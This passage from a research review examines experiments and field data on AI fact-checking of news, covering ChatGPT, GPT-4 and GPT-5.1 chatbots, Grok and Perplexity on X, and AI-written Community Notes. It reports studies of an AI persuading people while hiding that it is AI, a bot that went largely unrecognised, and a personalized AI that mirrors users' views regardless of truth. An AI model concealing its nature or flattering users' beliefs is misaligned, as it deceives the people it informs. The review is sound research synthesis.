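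The same calculation for sharing gives a rise of 4.6 points for true headlines and 5.0 for false ones, a net loss of 0.4. ChatGPT's fact-checks seem to have made people a little more willing to share both true and false headlines. The comparison of group averages confirmed this only for true headlines that ChatGPT labeled true and for false headlines that it labeled uncertain.

### Why the human fact-checks did better

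Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18.1 points, 15.6 of which came from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT could not have matched this gain because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, while the human fact-checks confirmed them all.

But accuracy explains only part of the difference. If ChatGPT had judged every headline correctly, and each correct verdict had kept the effect it had in the experiment, discernment would have risen by 4.8 − 2.9 = 1.9 points, still far short of 18.1. This estimate is rough because the 4.8 comes from only three headlines, but the gap is large, so the human fact-checks must also have been more persuasive than ChatGPT's verdicts when both were right.

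The format of the human-written checks may explain why. Each one began with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, followed by a note on whether the publisher was trustworthy and some brief evidence. ChatGPT's answers did not follow this structure, and many were hedged. One of the researchers wrote the human checks for the true headlines after reading the articles.

The two conditions also differed in ways unrelated to the text. Participants knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't tell the other group that people had written theirs. DeVerna's team added the human fact-checks later, at the request of the journal's reviewers. They tested them between March and June 2024 and compared the results with a control group from March 2023, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two. In the sharing part of the study, 60% of recruits in the human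 condition failed an attention check, compared with 50% in the control group. The researchers excluded these people, so the remaining participants in the two groups may not have been comparable.

The experiment therefore shows that clear and correct human fact-checks worked much better than an early chatbot's answers, but not that people prefer human authors. To test that, researchers would need to compare AI and human fact-checks with the same verdicts and format, and vary the named source separately.

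### When people choose whether to look

Participants who could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-check did so for slightly more than half of the headlines. About half of these participants opened nearly all the checks, and the rest opened only a few.

People who opened the check on a false headline were much more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. For false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, the difference was 29 points. When everyone saw the same fact-checks, belief in those headlines rose by only about 3 points, so most of the difference must come from who opened the checks and on which headlines. Some people may have looked for confirmation of something they already believed, then ignored the verdict when it disagreed with them. A platform that compared users who ask an AI about a post with users who don't would also have trouble separating the AI's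 effect from differences in who asks and about which posts.

### How much a better model would help

GPT-3.5 is now a poor guide to what AI fact-checkers can do. He and colleagues report that chatbots running on GPT-5.1 with web search correctly labelled 85–91% of false headlines and 80–91% of true ones, though the chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking websites where possible.

The net-effect formula gives an idea of what this improvement is worth. Suppose a newer model calls 85% of true headlines true and 15% false, and each verdict has the same effect as in DeVerna's experiment. The change in belief in true headlines would be:

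0.85 × 4.8 − 0.15 × 12.0 ≈ +2.3 points

With GPT-3.5 it was −0.9, so better accuracy on true headlines would add about 3 points to discernment. That would remove most of the loss but fall far short of the gain from human fact-checks. A newer model would need to be more persuasive as well as more accurate, and it may well be, since it can cite evidence that GPT-3.5 didn't have.

### AI verdicts alongside other readers and an expert

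On social media, people often see what others think of a post before they judge it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread*, recreated this with COVID-19 news. In the first of two experiments, 538 American crowdworkers judged stories after seeing the verdicts of earlier participants. Some also saw the verdict of an AI model tuned to be right 75% of the time. Correct AI verdicts made people more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate, whether the AI's verdict appeared before or after people formed a first opinion. The AI verdicts did not reliably change what people were willing to share.

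Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators When People Are Influenced*, added an expert and varied the AI's accuracy. They used 40 health headlines that were hard to judge; in a pilot study, people working alone were right about most of them only 50–60% of the time. In the main experiments, each participant saw verdicts from three, five or seven earlier participants, followed by one from an "expert" with a graduation cap icon. The researchers invented the expert's verdicts, half of which agreed with the AI.

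In the first two experiments, the "AI" verdicts came from the answer key, so they were always correct. The third used real verdicts from GPT-3.5, which was right 80% of the time, and from a simple statistical classifier, which was right 55% of the time. The table gives effects in standard deviations, relative to people who saw no AI verdict.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Expert | Discernment | Discernment in sharing |
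|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (201 people) | 100% | Claimed expertise | +1.04 | +0.41 |
| 2 (208 people) | 100% | Verified expertise | +1.15 | +0.32 |
| 3 (373 people) | 80% | Claimed expertise | +0.37 | No reliable change |
| 3 (same people) | 55% | Claimed expertise | No reliable gain | No reliable change |

The perfect AI had a very large effect, which Lu's team describe as an upper bound. The effect of the 80% accurate AI was only about a third as large. The two effects come from different groups of people, but they suggest how much experiments with perfect labels can overstate the benefit of a real system.

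The third experiment also shows why the benefit shrinks so fast. The next table gives the effect on the accuracy of a single judgement, again in standard deviations. These effects are smaller than those for discernment because single judgements vary much more than a person's average does.

| AI accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| 55% | +0.29 | −0.46 |

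Multiplying each effect by how often it occurs gives the overall result:

80% accurate AI: 0.80 × 0.23 − 0.20 × 0.41 ≈ +0.10

55% accurate AI: 0.55 × 0.29 − 0.45 × 0.46 ≈ −0.05

Both agree with the results from Lu's team, who measured a gain of 0.10 for the stronger system and a gap of 0.15 between the two systems. People followed the weaker system at least as readily as the stronger one. They could not tell which verdicts were wrong, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

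A wrong verdict did more damage than a right one did good. A simple model explains this. Suppose that people working without the AI are right with probability *p* and the AI is right with probability *a*. Suppose also that people adopt the AI's verdict on a share *f* of the headlines, regardless of whether it is correct, and use their own judgement on the rest. Then:

accuracy with AI = f × a + (1 − f) × p

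gain from AI = f × (a − p)

The AI helps only if it is more accurate than the people who use it. When *p* is above one half, as it was here, people's own answers are more often right than wrong, so a mistaken verdict can spoil more answers than a correct one can fix. Lu's figures imply that an AI would have to be right 61–64% of the time to help on these headlines, slightly more often than people in the pilot study were right on their own.

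When people follow a named source more readily, *f* rises, and the gain from a good system or the loss from a bad one grows in proportion.

### Whether AI outweighs an expert

Lu's team found that the AI influenced people more than the expert did. In the first experiment, a correct expert verdict multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.3 compared with a wrong expert verdict, and a correct AI verdict multiplied them by 2.1 compared with no AI verdict. With a verified expert, the figures were 1.8 and 2.2. This method favours the expert, because it compares a correct expert with a wrong one but a correct AI only with no AI.

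Part of the AI's influence was indirect. The earlier participants had also seen its verdict, so it changed the opinions that later participants read. When Lu's team adjusted for those opinions, the AI's figure in the second experiment fell to about 2.0, close to the verified expert's 1.8.

The AI helped most when it disagreed with the expert. In the first experiment, it raised discernment by 0.97 standard deviations when they disagreed and by 0.67 when they agreed. Since the AI was always right, the expert was wrong every time they disagreed, and people had more to gain from a second opinion.

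These experts were a weak stand-in for professional fact-checkers. Each was an anonymous icon at the end of a list of strangers' opinions, gave no reasons, and in the first two experiments was wrong half the time. So the results don't show that an AI label would outweigh one from Reuters or PolitiFact. They suggest that once an AI has wrongly labelled a post, a correct comment from one knowledgeable user may not be enough to reverse the label's effect.

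### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

A language model can explain a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, read relevant Wikipedia passages, judged whether each claim was true and explained why. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

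Participants were in one of five groups of 16. The table shows how often they judged claims correctly.

| Help given | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as the 73% for people who read the passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when an explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help at all. The explanation readers would have done slightly better overall by accepting all of ChatGPT's verdicts, which were right 78% of the time.

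Participants used some judgement of their own. Correct explanations fixed about two-thirds of the judgements that would otherwise have been wrong (26 of 39 percentage points), while wrong explanations made wrong only about 29% of those that would otherwise have been right (14 of 49 percentage points). People who could judge a claim correctly without help probably knew something about it, which would make them harder to mislead.

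When participants did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes, then listed facts that showed the claim was true. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their mistakes rarer but harder to spot.

Showing ChatGPT's arguments for both sides protected people from its mistakes, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% when its single explanation would have been wrong. But it also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when that explanation would have been right. With a model that is right 78% of the time, the change costs more than it gains:

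0.22 × 21 − 0.78 × 14 ≈ −6 points

By the same calculation, showing both sides helps overall only if the model is right less than 60% of the time, so there is less reason to do it as models improve. Adding the Wikipedia passages to the single explanation looks more promising, because it didn't lower accuracy when ChatGPT was right. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, but in groups this small the improvement could be due to chance. People also needed 2.7 minutes per claim.

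*CANDY* (2025), a later Chinese study, was more favourable to language models. At every level of education, people who had a language model's help checked claims more accurately than people who worked alone or searched the web. Those with both a model and web search did best. The researchers still concluded that current models were not suitable for fact-checking without human oversight.

Neither study gave participants fact-checks written by people, so neither can show whether an equally fluent human explanation of a wrong verdict would be just as misleading.

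### Warnings on accurate content

The idea of a tainted truth effect comes from research on eyewitness memory, which found that people warned about a misleading account of an event also rejected accurate details in it. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) tested mistaken warnings on news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people. Participants relied on the labels when deciding whether to trust the news, even when the labels were wrong.

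Horne and Nevo argue that following warnings without checking them is a reasonable habit applied in the wrong circumstances. People are used to human-written warnings that are mostly correct, so the habit usually works. If they are right, people may at first trust AI labels because human fact-checkers have been reliable. A platform that replaced human labels with less accurate AI ones could mislead people for some time before they adjusted, and they might then start to ignore correct warnings too.

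Real AI errors also misled people in experiments. Besides the 12-point fall in belief in DeVerna's study, people in Lu's third experiment were 0.27 standard deviations less willing to share true health stories that the 80% accurate AI had labeled false. A study by He and colleagues found that mistaken verdicts from a much newer model still moved people's trust in the wrong direction.

It remains unclear whether people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's, as research on algorithm aversion would predict. Lu's participants learned which headlines were false only after they had finished, so the AI's mistakes could not reduce their trust in it during the experiment. On a real platform, other users, journalists or the author of a wrongly labelled post may expose a mistake within hours. An experiment could test the effect by showing people the same mistaken warning attributed to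 a human or an AI, telling them it was wrong, and measuring how much they follow the next warning.

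## Warnings tailored to the reader and delivered in conversation

In most experiments, every participant sees the same warning. An AI system could write a different one for each reader or answer each reader's objections. Human fact-checkers don't have time to do either for millions of people.

Researchers use "tailoring" to mean several things. An AI system can word its advice to suit the shortcuts readers already use to judge news. It can warn readers before they form an opinion. It can learn one person's standards of credibility and apply them to new posts. Or it can write an explanation to suit a reader's politics, age or education. Only learning a person's standards changes the verdict, so two readers with different standards could see opposite labels on the same post.

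### Wording and timing

In *Tailoring heuristics and timing AI interventions for supporting news veracity assessments*, Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2021) first asked people why they believed or disbelieved news articles. On familiar topics, the most common reasons were whether an article fitted their beliefs (29%), whether it fitted what they knew (22%) and whether they trusted its source (14%).

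The researchers then placed AI advice above articles on familiar topics (climate change and vaccination) or on COVID-19, which was new at the time. The table gives the wording for true articles; false articles had the opposite statement. The percentages are the share of participants who judged an article correctly, excluding those who answered "might or might not".

| Advice | Familiar topics | COVID-19 |
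|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 72% |
| "Our smart AI system believes this article" | 82% | 84% |
| "Our smart AI system indicates this is a trusted news source" | 83% | 93% |
| "Our smart AI system rates this article as accurate and reliable" | 84% | 93% |

Horne and colleagues call the last two statements tailored because these statements mention the source or the content, which readers use as shortcuts. But everyone in a group saw the same wording, so the advice was tailored to readers in general, not to individuals.

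On COVID-19, the tailored statements did nine points better than the generic one, but the evidence is borderline. The reported p-values of 0.04 come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give 0.07 to 0.08. The generic statement is also oddly worded because it describes software as able to "believe" articles, and a plainer one might have done better.

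The evidence on timing is stronger. AI advice made no difference on familiar topics but raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points on COVID-19. *How Topic Novelty Impacts the Effectiveness of News Veracity Interventions*, a companion article, argues that people had not yet formed firm beliefs about the new disease. Participants' comments fit this explanation, as many argued from their existing views on familiar topics, while on COVID-19 they more often mentioned the writing, the evidence or the source. However, the team began collecting responses on familiar topics in November 2019 and collected those on COVID-19 in April 2020, using different articles, so novelty was not the only difference.

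Dorit Nevo, quoted by Gallagher in *When a Story is Breaking, AI Can Help Consumers Identify Fake News*, advises anyone fighting fake news to "start right away with messaging that is reasoned and direct". AI is faster than human fact-checkers. But an AI system has the least evidence when a story is new, and these experiments used only correct advice.

The formula from the previous section, gain = f × (a − p), shows why this matters. On COVID-19, readers alone were right 72% of the time (*p*) and the AI always was (*a*), so the results imply that readers adopted the generic advice on about 43% of articles (*f*) and the tailored advice on 75%. With a less accurate AI, tailoring would enlarge both the gain and the loss in readers' accuracy:

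| AI accuracy | Generic advice | Tailored advice |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +6 points | +10 points |
| 60% | −5 points | −9 points |

### An AI trained on one person's judgements

In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) built an AI system that learned from one user's judgments of tweets and predicted how that user would judge other tweets. It did not assess whether the tweets were true.

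Each participant judged three feeds of 26 tweets about COVID-19. The participant's answers on the first feed trained two identical copies of the AI. During the second feed, one copy made predictions that the participant could not see. During the third, the other copy displayed its predictions beside the tweets. Both copies kept learning from the participant's answers. Since the copies started out identical and the researchers randomly split the tweets between the two feeds, the copies should have predicted equally well. Any extra agreement with the AI on the third feed should therefore come from seeing the predictions.

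Among the 50 participants whose AI worked properly, agreement with its predictions was 65.6% when they were hidden and 74.7% when they were visible. Seeing the predictions removed about a quarter of the disagreements (9.1 of 34.4 percentage points), even though participants knew that the AI was only imitating them and that their task was to correct it.

The AI's influence also grew as participants judged more tweets, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues interpret as increasing reliance. Another reason may be that the AI learns from a user's answer when the user accepts a visible prediction, so it can come to agree with the user partly because it trained on answers it had influenced. The hidden predictions also always came before the visible ones, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the overall difference.

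When participants wrote down a reason for their judgement, they agreed with the visible AI no more often than with the hidden one. Having to give a reason may make people reconsider, and participants changed their answers more often on those tweets. But they also tended to give reasons when they felt confident, and confident people are harder to persuade.

The researchers measured agreement, not correctness, so none of this shows that the AI made anyone more accurate. Someone who wrongly rejects evidence that vaccines are safe would get an AI that rejects it too. One participant saw this problem, saying "the AI will cater to that, and I don't necessarily want that". Such a system reduces disagreement with its users by giving them different verdicts on the same claim, so it is a poor substitute for a fact-checker's label.

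### Explanations written for a type of reader

Most systems that tailor warnings to a reader's politics or background keep the verdict the same and change the argument for it. Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MisinfoEval* with American crowdworkers, who could click a button in a simulated news feed to see a correct "true" or "false" label and an explanation.

The first phase gave everyone the same explanations and included a small attribution experiment. One version credited the verdict to "an AI model trained on a large-scale corpus of web data", and another to "non-partisan fact-checkers". After seeing the label, people judged 91.0% of headlines correctly with the AI version and 90.0% with the fact-checker version, a difference too small to separate them. On medical headlines, the figures were 92.0% and 92.3%. But participants answered just after reading the correct verdict,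 and the researchers recorded new answers only from those who had clicked to see it. The test therefore shows that people were about equally willing to accept either source once they had chosen to look.

In the second phase, GPT-4 wrote explanations meant to appeal to a reader of a given gender, race, age, education and political leaning. The prompt included an instruction not to mention that it was AI. One explanation, written for a young, white, conservative man without much education, covered why a headline about the arrest of Anthony Fauci was false and included the advice "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate."

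Gabriel and colleagues counted an explanation as matched if it fitted the reader on at least two of the five attributes, and no explanation fitted on more than three. Readers rated the helpfulness of matched explanations 2.90 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.71 for generic ones and 2.61 for mismatched ones.

A separate test with 157 people measured accuracy, which was 85.9% with matched explanations and 76.7% in the comparison group. The paper calls this group "non-personalized" in one place but elsewhere says its members saw mismatched explanations. If they did, the nine-point gap combines any benefit of a good match with any harm from a bad one. In the helpfulness ratings, about a third of the gap between matched and mismatched explanations arose because mismatched ones were rated below generic ones. Generic GPT-4 explanations had produced 93.9% accuracy in the first phase. That phase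 had different participants, but its result gives no sign that matched explanations work better than good generic ones.

Tailoring also changed the writing in ways that readers might find insulting. Telling GPT-4 that the reader was educated made its language more formal and harder to read, while telling it that the reader was Black made its language less formal. Describing the reader as liberal rather than conservative made almost no difference to length, readability or formality. GPT-4 always received the correct verdict, but 24% of its explanations supported it with faulty reasoning.

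Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, put a tailored AI into a small social network. Around the 2024 presidential election, 1,265 people rated political statements from 1 to 5, saw three responses, and then rated the statements again. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while in the other group one came from a bot that was given the statement's veracity and adapted its argument to the news sources and style of argument the user was predicted to prefer.

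Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average with the bot and 0.10 without it. Participants could also choose whom to follow, and 70% of those who encountered the bot followed it at least once. They also tended to follow people who were more accurate. The bot had no AI label, although participants knew that a bot might be present. Only 51% of those who encountered it said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot, so its influence did not depend on everyone recognising it as AI.

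The experiment doesn't show that tailoring helped, because the control group had no AI. The bot took the place of an ordinary participant and was well informed and always right, so an untailored bot might have done just as well. Lu and colleagues found that accurate AI verdicts, which were the same for everyone, improved judgement among people who could see others' opinions.

### Conversations with politically slanted chatbots

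He and colleagues let people question a chatbot about headlines in real time. They ran two experiments, with 412 and 293 American adults, using chatbots based on GPT-5.1 with web search. One chatbot was told to reflect a left-wing outlook and could search only left-leaning outlets, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Participants saw examples of the outlets each would use, such as The Guardian or Fox News, but the researchers did not tell them outright that the chatbots were liberal or conservative.

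Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot, which had to open with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable" and cite at least three sources. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but had to ask at least one before rating the headline again. In the first experiment, everyone used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In the second, people chose a chatbot and used it throughout.

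The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. When the headline was false, a wrong verdict raised trust only a third to a little over half as much as a correct verdict lowered it, possibly because people already found those headlines implausible.

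The chatbots still helped overall because they were usually right. The less accurate of the two correctly labelled at least 80% of true headlines. Even if all its other verdicts on true headlines had been "false", the average change in trust in the first experiment would have been:

0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 ≈ +0.55 points

This result for true headlines is much better than the one DeVerna's team found with GPT-3.5. He and colleagues suggest that web search, more recent headlines and live conversation explain the difference. They also expect general-purpose chatbots to make more mistakes than their own, which they set up for fact-checking.

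The estimates for wrong verdicts are less certain than those for correct ones. The chatbots usually gave the same verdict each time someone asked about a headline, so the mistakes were probably concentrated in a small set of headlines that may have been unusual in other ways.

The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Some of the change could have come from rating a headline a second time, or from guessing what the researchers wanted. But neither explanation easily accounts for trust in true headlines rising after one verdict and falling after the opposite one.

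Political match mattered little. It made no reliable difference to how much trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines in the first experiment, what mattered was the combination of a politically distant chatbot and a politically distant headline. He and colleagues measured both distances in steps on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Their regression implies that each extra step between the reader and the chatbot changed trust by:

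0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline)

For a headline four steps from the reader's politics, each extra step between reader and chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A chatbot three steps further away would therefore raise trust by about 0.3 points less, a third of the usual gain from a correct verdict. For headlines close to the reader's own politics, the chatbot's leaning made no reliable difference. The second experiment did not find this combined effect of headline and chatbot politics, but it was poorly suited to detecting it because most people chose a chatbot that shared their politics. About 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

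People may therefore prefer a chatbot from their own side but still be persuaded by one that isn't. This agrees with the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a fact-checker from the opposing side was nearly as effective as one from the participant's own side.

He and colleagues did not include human fact-checkers, so their experiments cannot show whether AI does better or worse than people. They also did not test a fixed label or a written fact-check, so the large changes in trust could have come from the evidence, from having questions answered, or from spending longer on each headline.

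### Tailoring, information or conversation

The best evidence on why AI conversations work comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI system then argued against their reasons. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time.

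The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were about half as long. A single tailored message also worked in place of the conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments. This suggests that participants were not mainly deferring to a machine, because the AI still told them that the theory was false.

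The first experiment's groups were large enough to detect a halving of the effect, but could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. More importantly, every message that argued against the theory addressed the participant's own reasons. The experiments therefore show that facts matter and that conversation is not essential, but they do not show whether the same facts would have worked in a message written for everyone.

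Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, compared a tailored AI conversation with a generic text. They recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed the myth with an AI system, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The tailored conversation reduced belief more than the passage did, both immediately and ten days later. After two months, the two were equally effective, and both still reduced belief more than the unrelated chat. But the conversation was interactive as well as tailored, and it challenged the myth more directly than the passage did, so any of these differences could explain its early advantage.

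Corbett and Tangen also cite a 2022 study by Dersch and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of tailoring. Teachers who read a text that addressed their own earlier answers changed their minds more than teachers who read a generic refutation. Because the study involved no conversation, it suggests that responding to a person's reasons can help by itself.

That benefit may not carry over to warnings on social media. People who have believed a myth for years can explain why, and an AI system can respond to their reasons. Someone who has just seen a headline may have no reasons for believing it, and a platform would have to ask for any they did have before the AI could respond to them.

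Talking with an AI system also doesn't seem to make people better at judging news on their own. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% while they discussed news images and headlines with an AI system, but returned to 60% on new items without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. An AI system may therefore need to check each new claim, as a label would.

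A single experiment could separate the possible causes. Everyone would first give their reasons for believing or doubting a claim, because explaining a belief can itself change it. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- a bare verdict
- a generic message with evidence
- a message with the same evidence, arranged to answer the participant's reasons
- a conversation that used the same evidence to answer those reasons

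Comparing neighbouring groups would give the value of each part:

value of evidence = generic message − bare verdict

value of tailoring = tailored message − generic message

value of conversation = conversation − tailored message

The generic and tailored messages would need to be equally long and direct. The study should include true claims and some wrong verdicts, to show whether each addition also makes mistakes more persuasive. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between neighbouring groups would take about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 in all.

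To compare AI with people, the researchers would need to repeat all four conditions with a human as the named source, using messages that people had actually written. Corbett and Tangen cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues in which an AI system was about as persuasive in conversation as other participants, who were not professional fact-checkers. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. A fair test would therefore give the human writers time to research each claim, although a platform could rarely do the same.

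## Evidence from X: Grok, Perplexity and AI-written Community Notes

AI fact-checks reach users of X in two ways. A user can tag a chatbot such as Grok or Perplexity in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true, and the chatbot answers in the same thread. An automated writer can also propose a Community Note, which X marks as AI-created for the contributors who rate it. Unlike participants in an experiment, these users choose which posts to question and which notes to rate.

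### Asking a chatbot

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Since people choose between the chatbots partly along party lines, comparing the two groups of users would not show which chatbot is more persuasive.

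Few people see Grok's replies. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X for *Asking Grok*. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so Grok works more like an adviser to the person who asks than like a warning that everyone who sees the post can read. About 77% of users asked Grok only one question.

Grok's advantage over Community Notes is speed. Users who wanted to verify a post typically asked Grok about six hours after it appeared, and Grok's median response time across all requests was under three minutes. Helpful Community Notes typically took 21 hours. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that Grok's median response time was 59 seconds in early 2026, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post.

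### How often the chatbots agree with fact-checkers

Renault's team asked professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts that users had questioned. Wack and Warren report figures from the study's September 2026 revision, which used more posts.

| Version and chatbot | Posts | Chatbot agrees with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, Grok | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
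| Early 2026, Perplexity | 100 | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| September 2026, Grok-3 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

The right-hand column is a more realistic target than 100%, because a chatbot cannot agree with both fact-checkers when they disagree. In the early version, both chatbots fell significantly short of it. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API did better, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not reliably lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Some of the public chatbot's shortfall may therefore have come from how X set it up.

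The revised figures reduce Grok's shortfall from 9.5 points to 1.4. More than half of that change comes from lower agreement among the fact-checkers, and the rest from higher agreement with Grok. Professional fact-checkers seem to find many of these posts hard to classify, perhaps because users ask about posts that mix facts with opinion.

The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On another 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false, so the verdict a user gets sometimes depends on which chatbot they ask.

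Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts with Community Notes, using a sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Community Notes cannot confirm that a post is true, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors had vouched for posts in the sample in 2,981 notes, none of which X displayed. This limits how much notes can improve discernment. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

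X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok had called false (about 650 posts) and 1.6% of those it had called true (about 155). Grok had therefore called about a fifth of the posts with notes true. About 37% of the notes on those posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Excluding these, Grok contradicted the note on about one in eight of the posts with notes. Both Grok and the notes can be wrong, so the comparison doesn't show which was wrong when they disagreed.

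Users also get little help checking Grok's answers. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches.

### When people know which chatbot it is

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Those studies used different posts and participants, so randomly assigning people to AI or human fact-checks would better test whether the two are equally effective.

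Democratic and Republican participants responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to ones they knew came from Perplexity. A plausible reason is that partisans judge Grok by its owner, Elon Musk.

The result, like Chua and Han's comparison of American and Chinese models, suggests that people's response to a label depends on which AI it is attributed to, not just on whether it is attributed to AI. Hegemann's AI labels slightly reduced Republicans' engagement with false posts, but that may not predict how they would respond to a named chatbot.

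### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X does not simply average these ratings, because a large group of like-minded people could then push through any note they liked. Instead, its algorithm models each rating, in simplified form, as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

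The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. In practice, these viewpoints closely match political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

Suppose that 90 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and ten right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Everyone rates note A 0.8. The left-leaning raters give note B 1.0 and the right-leaning raters give it 0.2. Note B has the higher average, 0.92. But the model attributes part of its support to slant and estimates that a rater in the middle would give it only 0.6, so note A gets the higher helpfulness score. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores differences in generosity.)

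The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, which protects X from displaying a note because of a few lucky ratings. The pull matters less as ratings accumulate. For a note with *n* ratings, the effect is roughly:

final score = raw score × n / (n + k)

Here *k* sets the strength of the pull. If *k* is 10 and two notes each have a raw score of 0.50, the one with 22 ratings ends up with 0.34 and the one with 51 ends up with 0.42. If X displays notes that score at least 0.40, it will show only the second, although raters liked both equally. X's own team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it.

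### How AI writers take part

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. Anyone with a suitable account can run one, but it has to pass a test before contributors see its notes. X examines the AI writer's 50 most recent drafts. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A model trained on past ratings also checks whether the drafts address the post's claims without adding opinion.

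Each writer then has a daily quota that depends on its success:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

In general, a hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. An AI writer that raters dislike therefore can't publish much, so most AI notes come from the writers that have already done best. This raises the average success of AI notes for a reason unrelated to how well AI writes.

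AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned. A post can enter the largest list after a single signal of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok whether it is true. People who ask Grok about a post therefore help decide which posts AI writers consider.

Miller and colleagues report that AI-written notes are marked in purple text on the rating form and on the note's own page. Raters therefore judge these notes with the AI source disclosed, but ordinary readers who see only the note beneath a post may not realise that AI wrote it.

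### A field test of AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini assessed whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote no note for about 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they didn't seem misleading enough, and for about another 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

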